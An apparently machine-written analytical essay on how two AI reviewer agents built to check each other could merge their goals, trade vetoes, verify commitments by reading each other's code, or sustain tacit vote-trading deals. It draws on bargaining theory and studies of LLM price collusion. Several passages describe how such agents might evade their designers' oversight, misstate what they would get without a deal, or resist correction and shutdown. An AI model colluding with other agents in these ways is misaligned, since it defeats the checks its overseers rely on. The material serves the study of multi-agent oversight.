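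The economist Amartya Sen made another objection. Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, but Sen pointed out that these utility functions describe choices under risk and needn't measure how well off anyone is. This is important for ethics but matters much less for a merger, because each agent needs to know only whether the merger raises its own expected utility.

### When the sum gives everything to one side

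A successor that weights two goals 60–40 doesn't generally divide resources 60–40. Suppose the paperclip AI values every extra paperclip as much as the last, the thumbtack AI values thumbtacks the same way, and a tonne of metal makes equally many of either. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets more value from each tonne by making paperclips, so it makes no thumbtacks. Unless war would be very destructive, the thumbtack AI would do better to fight for its 40% chance of winning. With diminishing returns, the thumbtack AI would get a share. For example, if each AI values a share s of the universe at √s, the successor devotes about 69% to paperclips and 31% to thumbtacks.

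Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai described a version of this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In the example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each gets 1 point if its product takes up at least 60% of the universe and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both can fail, for example if each product takes up half. A successor that maximised the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

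Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss, but the successor would have no reason to toss the coin, because an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a lottery above every one of its possible results. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard may be unable to agree on a rational successor, yet able to agree on an "irrational" one.

The economist Peter Diamond had criticised the same feature of Harsanyi's planner as unfair in 1967. If only one of two people can have a prize, the planner sees no difference between tossing a coin and giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the second person deserved a chance. In Dai's example, the AI that would lose out has a selfish reason to make the same complaint.

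The AIs could toss the coin before building the successor, and then give it the winner's goal. In later forum discussions, some people proposed a general version in which the AIs bargain over a probability for each possible set of weights and then draw one set at random. This lets them reach any efficient outcome. Others replied that such a successor doesn't represent the parties' joint preferences, since all the compromise is in the lottery. A lottery like this could leave designers with a review system that has none of Caution's goals. With the original scores, though, neither reviewer would want an even chance of its own project or the other's, because that is worth only 3 points to each, compared with 6 for passing both.

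### Agreeing on the weights

Requiring that no gains be wasted doesn't determine how much weight each player's goals get. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that even a machine that serves only one player is Pareto optimal, because helping the second player would leave the first worse off. The players will accept only a machine that gives each of them at least what they could get without a deal, and they may still disagree about how to divide any gains beyond that.

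The value handshake sets the weights by strength. This can fail even when both agents know exactly how strong they are. Suppose that without a merger Growth and Caution will fight for control of the review system, Growth will win with probability 0.8, and the winner will pass only its own project. Growth then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 points and Caution expects −0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. A merger with w = 0.8 would pass only A and leave Caution at −4, so Caution would rather fight. But passing A for certain and B with probability 0.5 would be better for both than fighting, since Growth would expect 8 points and Caution 1.

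The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point,

(u_G − d_G) · (u_C − d_C),

where d_G and d_C are their scores at that point. Nash proved that only this rule is efficient, treats the parties symmetrically, doesn't depend on the units, and gives the same answer if options it didn't choose disappear. For the two reviewers, passing both projects gives a product of 6 × 6 = 36, and no lottery does better. Doubling Caution's scores doubles every product, so it doesn't change the choice.

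Nash's rule also favors the stronger side, but through the disagreement point. Suppose that without a deal there is an even chance that the designers will lose patience and pass A alone. Growth's expected score without a deal is then 5 points, and Caution's is −2. The product of their gains is now largest if A passes for certain and B passes with probability 0.725, which gives Growth an expected 7.1 points and Caution 3.25.

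Choosing w can't reliably produce this result. The weight that fits it is exactly 5/7, at which the merged agent doesn't care whether B passes, so nothing makes it pass B 72.5% of the time. Geometrically, every point along one edge of the figure is optimal at that weight, but the agents need one particular point on it. Critch lists this among the open problems and suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the boundary is curved and each choice of weights gives a single point.

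Each agent also has a reason to lie about what it would get without a deal, which may be a more serious problem. If Growth convinces Caution that the designers are about to lose patience, Growth gains 1.1 points, whether or not this is true, and Caution loses 2.75. Critch warns that players may exaggerate what they would get without a deal in this way. They may also threaten each other to get a better deal. An AI that could destroy half of what another values might demand a larger weight in return for not doing so.

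The agents also need to agree on which rule to use, and each will favour a rule that helps it. Alexander suggested that strong AIs might give weaker ones extra weight, as insurance against having turned out weak themselves. Issawiki replies that it isn't clear which entities such an agreement would count. If it counted all of them, an agent could increase its side's share by creating more entities like itself, which is easy for software that can run many copies of itself.

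Disputes of this kind could prevent a merger even though both agents would gain from one. Growth and Caution have less to argue about than most, because any weight between 2/7 and 5/7 leads to the same decision on their two projects. But a merger also covers later projects. A project that gave Growth 3 points and took 4 from Caution would go ahead only if w were above 4/7.

### When the agents expect different things

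Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone attaches the same probabilities to the outcomes of each option, but reviewers with different jobs may well disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem then becomes an impossibility result. If two individuals have different utility functions and different probabilities, but agree about at least one pair of options, no agent with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities can respect all their unanimous preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the condition that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if some individual does. Society can then respect everybody's preferences only if everyone shares one set of probabilities.

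Mongin and Pivato give the example of a gamble in which one person gains 20 in the first of two possible situations and loses 10 in the second, while another person's payoffs are reversed. Each thinks the situation that favours them has a probability of 60%, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and both want the gamble. They agree only because they disagree about the facts and also want different results. Mongin and Pivato call this spurious unanimity and doubt that society should respect it. Two agents designing their own successor would not have this reason to refuse such a gamble, since each expects to gain from it.

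Critch and Russell worked out what kind of successor would satisfy both agents. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

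No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. If her weight is above 2/3, it gives her the whole cake, and if her weight is in between, it splits the cake. Dai originally proposed averaging the two AIs' probabilities as well as their utilities. With equal weights, that robot would always split the cake, and Alice and Bob would both choose the bet over it.

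Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must shift weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. If w is Growth's original weight, its new weight is

w′ = w · P_G / (w · P_G + (1 − w) · P_C),

where P_G and P_C are the probabilities that Growth and Caution gave to what the machine then observed. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much the machine cares about each party's goals.

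Suppose Growth and Caution merge with equal weights. Growth puts the chance that sales will rise next quarter at 80% and Caution puts it at 20%, and the sales figures don't affect the value of either project. If sales rise, Growth's weight becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and Caution's becomes 0.2. Project A is now worth 14 × 0.8 − 4 = 7.2 to the merged agent and project B is worth 10 − 14 × 0.8 = −1.2, so it approves A and rejects B. If sales don't rise, the weights are swapped, so it rejects A and approves B.

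Both agents want these terms when they sign. Growth expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 points, Caution expects the same by its own probabilities, and passing both projects would give each of them only 6. If the disagreement were smaller, with Growth at 70% and Caution at 30%, the winner's weight would rise only to 0.7, which is below 5/7, and the merged agent would still pass both projects. Both agents would want that too, because each would expect only 5.8 points from a bet at those odds.

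For the designers, the bet is less harmful at first, since one project passes instead of two, but it causes trouble later. With a weight of 0.8, the merged agent will accept a loss of almost 4 points to Caution for each point that Growth gains. If Growth wins a second bet at the same odds, the limit rises to 16, and after a third it is 64. By then Growth has more than 98% of the weight in a merger that began as an even compromise. It gained that weight by predicting sales well, which has no bearing on how much accidents matter.

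Critch acknowledges that this is counterintuitive but argues that players who want an efficient deal have to accept it, because otherwise they pass up a bet that both want. Critch and Russell add that, in practice, the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. A separate Caution agent that had lost its bet could go back to using its veto, whereas a full merger would leave no separate Caution agent to do so.

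The same successor can be described with fixed weights. Growth, which gives sales an 80% chance of rising, can instead treat both results as equally likely and count everything 1.6 times if sales rise and 0.4 times if they don't. Caution swaps these multipliers. Equal weights then give Growth four times Caution's influence if sales rise, just as before. Mongin and Pivato reject this approach in the theory of social welfare because the probabilities no longer represent what anyone believes, but that need not be a problem for agents that only want a workable deal.

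A more practical limitation is that Critch's result assumes each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Agents would normally learn something from each other's opinions first. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people think there is a 49% chance of one situation, 2% of a second and 49% of a third. One then learns that it isn't the third, and the other learns that it isn't the first. Each now gives the second a probability of only 4%, but if they shared what they had learned, they would know it was certain. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such evidence, but leaves open how this would work. Agents that share their evidence will have less to bet on, and so will two reviewers built on the same underlying model if they share most of its beliefs.

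### Whether trained networks could merge

All of this assumes that the agents have utility functions they can read, weigh and add together. Today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training, and nobody writes a utility function into them. When Dai returned to mergers in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a commenter raised this difficulty. Even an AI that behaves as if it maximises something might encode its goals in a form that is hard to extract.

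Dai replied that the AIs could merge their goals without writing them down. They could find the parts of their networks that encode the goals, then optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. To set the weights, they would probably also need to understand how those parts work, because of the same problem of units: a 10 from one network doesn't mean the same as a 10 from another.

If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of its network, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that had separable goals and were nearly as capable, because those AIs could merge and coordinate better. That may be true over a long period of competition, but it assumes that AIs can have separable goals without losing much capability and that merging brings large advantages. It gives little reason to expect separable goals in the models a company might use as reviewers today.

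*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 forum post, is more sceptical. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The comparison seems fair for trained networks, because having all the parameters is very different from knowing what they do.

Reviewers that get their goals from written instructions would find a crude merger much easier. Their designers have already put the goals into words, separate from the network, so a successor needs only new instructions that combine both sets of goals. The same is true if the designers keep the scores as numbers that the agents can look up and add. But a model told to give output 60% of the weight and safety 40% wouldn't necessarily approve exactly the projects with a positive weighted sum, since its training also affects its judgement. The reviewers would also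 need permission to start another agent and let it cast their votes, which the designers can refuse. The reviewers could instead keep their separate votes and both follow the combined instructions, as in Dai's proposal for minds that rewrite themselves.

In another forum discussion, a participant argued that AIs' ability to coordinate will improve gradually, so people will see power concentrating in merged AIs and have time to react. This is more reassuring about superintelligences dividing up a galaxy than about two reviewers following one set of instructions, because the reviewers' designers would still see two agents casting two votes.

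In the 2019 post, Dai also identified an obstacle that doesn't depend on how networks encode goals. An AI is corrigible if it lets people shut down or change both it and its successors. Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. If the successor accepts correction, people could remove the other AI's goals from it whenever they liked. If it doesn't, the corrigible AI has helped build something its overseers can't control.

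Dai saw this as a drawback, because safe AIs that can't merge might lose out to unsafe ones that can. Dai also thought that people couldn't count on the law to protect them if AIs merged. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with each other through the same laws that protect people's property. Merged AIs would have no conflicts with each other, so they wouldn't need those laws.

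The obstacle helps designers who want their reviewers to stay separate, but it doesn't stop two reviewers from merging if both accept correction from the same people. Their successor could accept correction from those people too, and the designers could then undo the merger if they noticed it. Making the reviewers corrigible in different ways might work better. Suppose Growth accepts changes to its goals only from the production department, and Caution only from the safety department. If either department could change the successor's goals by itself, it could remove the goals that came from the other agent, so both agents would have a reason to refuse the merger. They could still agree on a successor that changes its goals only when both departments consent, but then neither department could correct it alone.

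## Private information, verification and enforcement

Growth and Caution can profit from a trade or a merger only if each can find out what the other will accept and rely on it to keep its word. States in a dispute have the same problem, and political scientists have studied it closely because failure to solve it can lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational states from reaching or keeping a settlement that would spare both sides the losses of war.

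Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100. The stronger would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger side then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting and the weaker side expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The weaker side would rather give up as much as 70 than fight, so any share for the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both. If the prize is worth 1, the stronger side wins with probability p, and the costs are c₁ for the stronger side and c₂ for the weaker, the range of possible deals runs from

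p − c₁ to p + c₂.

Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a settlement.

This assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. Fearon gives three reasons bargaining can fail: the sides may have private information and a motive to misstate it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be indivisible.

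### Why the two sides may not find the deal

Suppose the stronger side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while the weaker side puts its own chance at 60%. The stronger side now wants at least 70 and the weaker side at least 50, which together is more than the prize. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 120%.

Fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information. Each side knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other doesn't. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each wants good terms and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

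In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by revealing how it planned to win. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

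Threats that carry no risk or sacrifice are uninformative, because if they could persuade the other side to demand less, a side unwilling to fight would make them too. A signal is informative only if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. States often send such signals by mobilising troops, which itself increases the risk of war.

A side that can't tell what its opponent will accept may rationally risk a fight. In the example above, suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether the weaker side's cost of fighting is 10 or 30. The weaker side would concede up to 70 if its cost is 10 and up to 90 if it is 30. The stronger side can demand 70, which the other will accept in either case, or demand 90 and get only 50 if the other fights. If h is the probability that the cost is 30, demanding 90 is worth 90h + 50(1 − h) on average, which is more than 70 whenever h is above one half. The stronger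 side then demands 90, even though this may lead to a fight that both would have preferred to avoid.

Two reviewers can get stuck in the same way if each knows only its own scores. Growth might hold out for a second production line because it believes Caution badly wants the inspection programme. If Growth is wrong, Caution will refuse and neither agent's projects will pass.

### What private information costs

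Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a standard case no bargaining procedure can avoid this problem, however clever the agents that design it.

A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and any value within each range is possible. Both parties are risk-neutral and can pay in money. The theorem states that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

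- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then
- neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to them
- both parties act in their own interest, given how the other behaves
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

The theorem covers every kind of bargaining because, for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a procedure in which both parties report their values honestly and get the same results as in the game. So it is enough to show that no procedure with honest reporting works.

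A bargaining procedure has to give both parties a reason to report their values honestly. A seller who overstates the object's value gets a better price whenever the trade still goes through, and loses only trades that were barely worth making. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the possible gains from trade average 1/6. An efficient procedure would have to give each party, on average, the whole of that gain, or 2/6 in total, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

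Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, both parties name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. For example, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

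In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) reports that trade takes place with probability 9/32, although it would be worthwhile with probability 1/2. The average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6.

Caution could be the seller here, offering to approve a project in exchange for some of Growth's computing budget. The designers would benefit from the deals that fail, but the 44% of worthwhile trades that fail are the ones with the smallest gains. Caution would still sell its approval whenever Growth wanted a project much more than Caution minded it.

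Less sophisticated bargainers can do much worse. Crawford considers traders who assume the other party will name a price at random. They hold out for so much that they trade only when their values differ by at least 1/2, and they get a quarter of the possible gains. Traders who expect to face such a trader do better than traders in equilibrium, because they bargain less aggressively.

The theorem also has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade can be possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with only a few possible values. If the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with even odds, they can agree to trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, and they will make every trade that would benefit both. Reviewers that score projects on a coarse scale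 might be in a similar position. And if each can look up the other's scores, they have no private values to misstate.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Suppose Growth and Caution know each other's scores exactly and have agreed to pass both projects. They now vote at the same time, Growth on project B and Caution on project A. The first number in each cell is Growth's score and the second is Caution's.

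| | Caution approves A | Caution vetoes A |
|---|---|---|
| Growth approves B | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| Growth vetoes B | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Growth and Caution face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Growth scores more by vetoing B whatever Caution does, and Caution scores more by vetoing A whatever Growth does. If both veto, each gets 0 instead of 6.

People in this position can sign a contract and go to court if the other side breaks it. States usually have no such court, and neither do the two reviewers. But the reviewers may not need one if the voting software lets Caution approve A on condition that B passes too, because then neither agent has to trust the other. Designers could allow this by accident, for instance by letting reviewers vote on several projects as one package.

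Fearon argues that the lack of an enforcer matters only when someone would gain by breaking the deal, which can happen when striking first brings an advantage. In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose the stronger side would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if the other side did. To keep the peace, the stronger side then needs at least 75 − 10 = 65, and the weaker side needs at least 55 − 10 = 45. Together these exceed 100, so no peaceful division is stable, even though both sides would still prefer some divisions to a fight in which neither struck first. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help if the first strike removes the victim for good. The reviewers would face this problem if Growth could use a single approval to have Caution replaced.

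Fearon is less convinced that indivisible prizes cause wars. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the sides could pay compensation, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose two sides draw lots for such a prize, and the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning. If it loses, it gets 0 by accepting the result and expects 50 from fighting. Even a fair lottery won't prevent a fight unless someone enforces the result. Two reviewers that draw lots over a project have the same problem if both keep their vetoes.

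### Programs that read each other

AI agents might be able to make promises that people can't, because one program can read another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before choosing a move. A pair of programs is in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

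Suppose Growth and Caution each submit a program to vote on their behalf. Each program approves the other agent's project if the other program's text is identical to its own, and vetoes it otherwise. The texts match, so both projects pass and each agent scores 6. If Caution instead submits a program that always vetoes, the texts no longer match, so Growth's program vetoes too and Caution gets 0. Any other change to Caution's program would also make Growth's program veto B, so Caution can't gain by deviating, and neither can Growth.

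Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It is easy to understand but brittle, since a single extra space in one copy makes both sides veto.

Bárász and others proposed a more flexible approach in 2014, in which a program looks for a proof of what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell later extended it to programs with limited computing time. One such program, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof of up to k characters that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

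When two DupocBots meet, this looks circular, because each will approve only after proving that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circle. Leaving aside the limits on proof length, the argument goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs approve.
2. If P has a proof, each program will find it, learn that the other approves, and approve too. So if P is provable, P is true.
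3. This can itself be proved from the text of the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists. If k is large enough, both programs find it and both projects pass.

The programs' texts no longer have to match, and nobody can exploit the program as long as the proof system proves only true statements. If Caution's program will veto A, there can be no proof that it will approve A, so Growth's program vetoes B.

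The choice of default matters a lot. Duclaux and colleagues also considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that it cooperates with DupocBot, which defects. A computer has checked their proofs. A Caution agent using this trusting rule would end up with −4 points.

Simulation is another way to avoid the circle, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. Each program simulates the other and responds to the result, but with some small probability it acts without running the simulation. Suppose Growth's program approves outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies whatever Caution's program does in the simulation, and Caution's does the same. The nested simulations end after 20 steps on average, always with an approval, which each program above then copies. A Caution agent that switched to vetoing everything would get its 10 points only 5% of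 the time, or 0.5 on average, compared with 6 for cooperating.

### Language models reading programs and plans

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict how a program will behave by reading its code. They gave models 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models are probably better at this.

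The researchers then had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

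The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents turned to simple reciprocal strategies based on how the other side had played. This suggests that they relied more on experience than on reading code, and none had to prove anything formally. In a simulation where higher-scoring types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pure score-maximisers won in a coin-collecting game. Transparency therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. Hutter had similarly found in 2020 that agents trained by reinforcement learning didn't settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

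Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that formal analysis of an opponent's code is hopeless in practice unless the programs are of a special kind. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass replaced the code with short plain-English descriptions that everyone could read. In each round, one player could either share a sum of money equally or keep it all, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out which choice that player's description implied.

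The best of the nine strategies was "Mirror", which shares with exactly those who would share with it. Always sharing came second to last and never sharing came last. The set-up favoured reciprocity, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The model also only interpreted the strategies, and the rules bound every player to do what its description required. Two reviewers could easily exchange such descriptions, but nothing would oblige them to vote accordingly.

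### Building a successor under joint watch

Agents that can't commit themselves to a deal might jointly build something that binds them both. Dai's proposal for merging two AIs relies on this, and forum discussions have suggested how it might work. The two AIs would agree on a design, build the new AI in a place both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down.

Watching a successor being built may be easier than inspecting a finished mind, because the parties can choose a design that both understand. But a more capable builder might hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The last step, when the original AIs shut down, is also risky because each would like the other to go first. Transferring resources to the successor gradually reduces this risk. If the successor already controls 95% of the resources, an AI that refuses to shut down has few resources left to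 fight with.

Parties that remain separate after a deal have to keep checking on each other. In the essay on compromise from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines factions that make deals across galaxies and send inspectors to verify them. A distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors, so Tomasik thinks it would work better if each galaxy contained a balance of the factions, which could then restrain each other locally.

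The forum discussions also suggest that when one AI claims a secret advantage, such as a hidden weapon, the other can promise it a larger share if an agreed test confirms the claim. One objection is that revealing the weapon's existence may weaken it, much as Japan would have hurt its own position in 1904 by explaining its plans to Russia.

Cryptography could help with this through zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Caution could prove that project B is worth at least 8 points to it without disclosing the exact number. But the proof would have to start from a record that Growth already trusts, such as a score signed by the designers. Cryptography can also give a program a unique fingerprint, so each agent can check whether a program it is shown is the one it read earlier. The agents would still need trustworthy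 hardware, or help from their operator, to confirm that this program casts the vote.

### What the agents can't check

All of these methods work best on short, readable programs, and trained networks are neither short nor readable. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and expects bargaining to fail partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Two copies of one model might still predict each other fairly well, but such a prediction is much weaker than a proof.

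Suppose Growth can always replace a program that approves B with one that vetoes it, and Caution can't tell the two apart. Caution's program can't respond to the switch, so Growth makes it and gets 10 points instead of 6. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can always make such switches, the only stable outcomes in which neither agent randomises are those of the original game without any code-reading. For Growth and Caution, that means both veto. Testing the other agent on sample projects doesn't solve the problem if that agent can tell a test from a real vote.

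But agents don't need perfect verification to make a deal. Suppose Caution will veto A unless Growth commits itself to approving B, and Growth thinks Caution will then keep its side with probability q. Growth expects 6q − 4(1 − q) points from committing itself, which is more than the 0 it would get from a stand-off whenever q is above 0.4. Even if Caution were as likely to break the deal as to keep it, Growth would expect to gain 1 point. Duclaux and colleagues also found in experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other. So the designers can't assume that their reviewers will be unable to make deals just because interpretability is unsolved.

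A sound proof system can't prove a falsehood, however clever the AI using it, so the objection that an AI able to prove its good faith could also fake the proof is too strong. But an agent can still be misled by a valid proof. Growth might show Caution a program that provably approves B, then vote with a different one. Or the program might be genuine while the score it acts on is false. Both agents have to trust whatever confirms that the program is the one voting and that the score is true, and in a company that is usually equipment the designers control.

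### When power shifts

A deal may not last if one side expects to grow stronger, even if both sides intend to keep it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of two years. A fight this year would cost each side 10 and settle who gets the prize in both years. One side would have an 80% chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 20% chance next year.

The declining side expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year it would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a fight, so the rising side could demand 90 and leave it with 10, for a two-year total of at most 110. The declining side therefore attacks at once. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the declining side 155 over the two years and the rising side 45, since the rising side expects only 30 from a fight this year. But the rising side can't commit to asking for so little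 once it is strong.

In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later. This can happen even when both sides agree about the odds and understand each other's motives. The rising side may be able to prevent the attack by giving up part of what is making it stronger. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI, because capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, and suggests capping their growth to make peace between people and AI more likely.

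A full merger avoids later renegotiation if no separate agent remains to demand new terms, but a trade doesn't. If Growth promises to approve safety programmes next year in return for a production line today, an upgrade in the meantime might make Growth strong enough to break the promise. Caution might expect this, refuse the trade and keep using its veto, as the designers want.

However, the designers may have removed much of this instability by giving each agent a veto. Growth and Caution both still have one after an upgrade, so neither agent's position without a deal has changed. Their bargain could then last longer than one between rival states, unless the upgraded agent finds a way around the vote, for example by persuading Caution to drop its objections.

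## Deals reached without negotiation

When Growth and Caution vote only once on A and B, both cast vetoes because neither can rely on the other to keep a promise. If similar projects keep coming up, each agent can reward or punish the other with its next vote, which makes a tacit deal possible.

### Taking turns

Suppose the proposals alternate weekly between an inspection programme like B and a production line like A, starting with an inspection programme. Growth approves the first inspection programme without asking for anything in return. If Caution approves the production line that follows, Growth approves the next inspection programme. They continue this way until one of them vetoes a proposal, after which both veto everything.

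Whichever agent approves loses 4 points this week and gains 10 the next. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to next week's points compared with this week's. Keeping the pattern going is worth −4 + 10δ for every two weeks, and breaking it is worth 0 from then on. So both agents do better by approving if

δ ≥ 0.4.

An agent may care less about next week because the designers might end the reviews or replace the agent. If that is its only reason, a 40% chance of another week is enough to sustain the deal. An agent also gives up little by starting the pattern. At δ = 0.9, Growth expects to gain from approving the first inspection programme if there is at least a 13% chance that Caution will join in.

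But endless vetoes are stable too. If Caution will veto every production line whatever happens, Growth only loses points by approving inspection programmes. So the calculation shows that a tacit deal can last once it has begun, but not whether two agents would ever begin one.

A known end date undermines the pattern. If both agents know which project is the last, the agent voting on it has nothing to gain by approving. The other agent foresees this and vetoes the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier project. An uncertain end date avoids this problem, as long as another round is likely enough.

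The agents also need a record of earlier votes. An agent that starts each review without one can't reward an approval or punish a veto, so the other agent saves 4 points every time by vetoing. The project files can serve as that record if they show who approved what, because an agent that reads them can respond to votes it doesn't remember.

Finally, each agent has to notice when the other breaks the pattern. Suppose both projects come up every week and the agents vote at the same time. Each scores 6 a week under the deal, 10 in the week it breaks the deal, and 0 once the other retaliates. The threshold is again 0.4 if the other agent always notices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a formula for sellers who notice cheating only with probability ρ. With the reviewers' scores it becomes

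δ ≥ 4 / (4 + 6ρ),

which is 0.57 if an agent notices half of all breaches and 0.87 if it notices a tenth of them.

Votes are hard to hide in a system with two vetoes. If Growth votes for its production line and the project doesn't go ahead, Growth can tell that the other agent blocked it. The designers could make this less certain by rejecting some projects themselves without revealing who had blocked them. An agent that retaliated after every rejection would then soon end the deal by mistake, while a more forgiving agent would let the other get away with some cheating.

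### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Most of the evidence on tacit deals between algorithms comes from simulated markets. Two sellers of similar goods can each gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does, so their problem resembles the reviewers'. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had copies of a simple learning algorithm set prices against each other. The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in each situation. The copies settled above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and then both returned to the higher price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that other researchers have shown similar prices can arise because the algorithms experiment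 too little, so high prices alone don't prove that algorithms are coordinating.

Q-learning also needs long and costly training, which made it doubtful that firms would use it. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Each agent could see the other's past prices but couldn't send it messages. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions their combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

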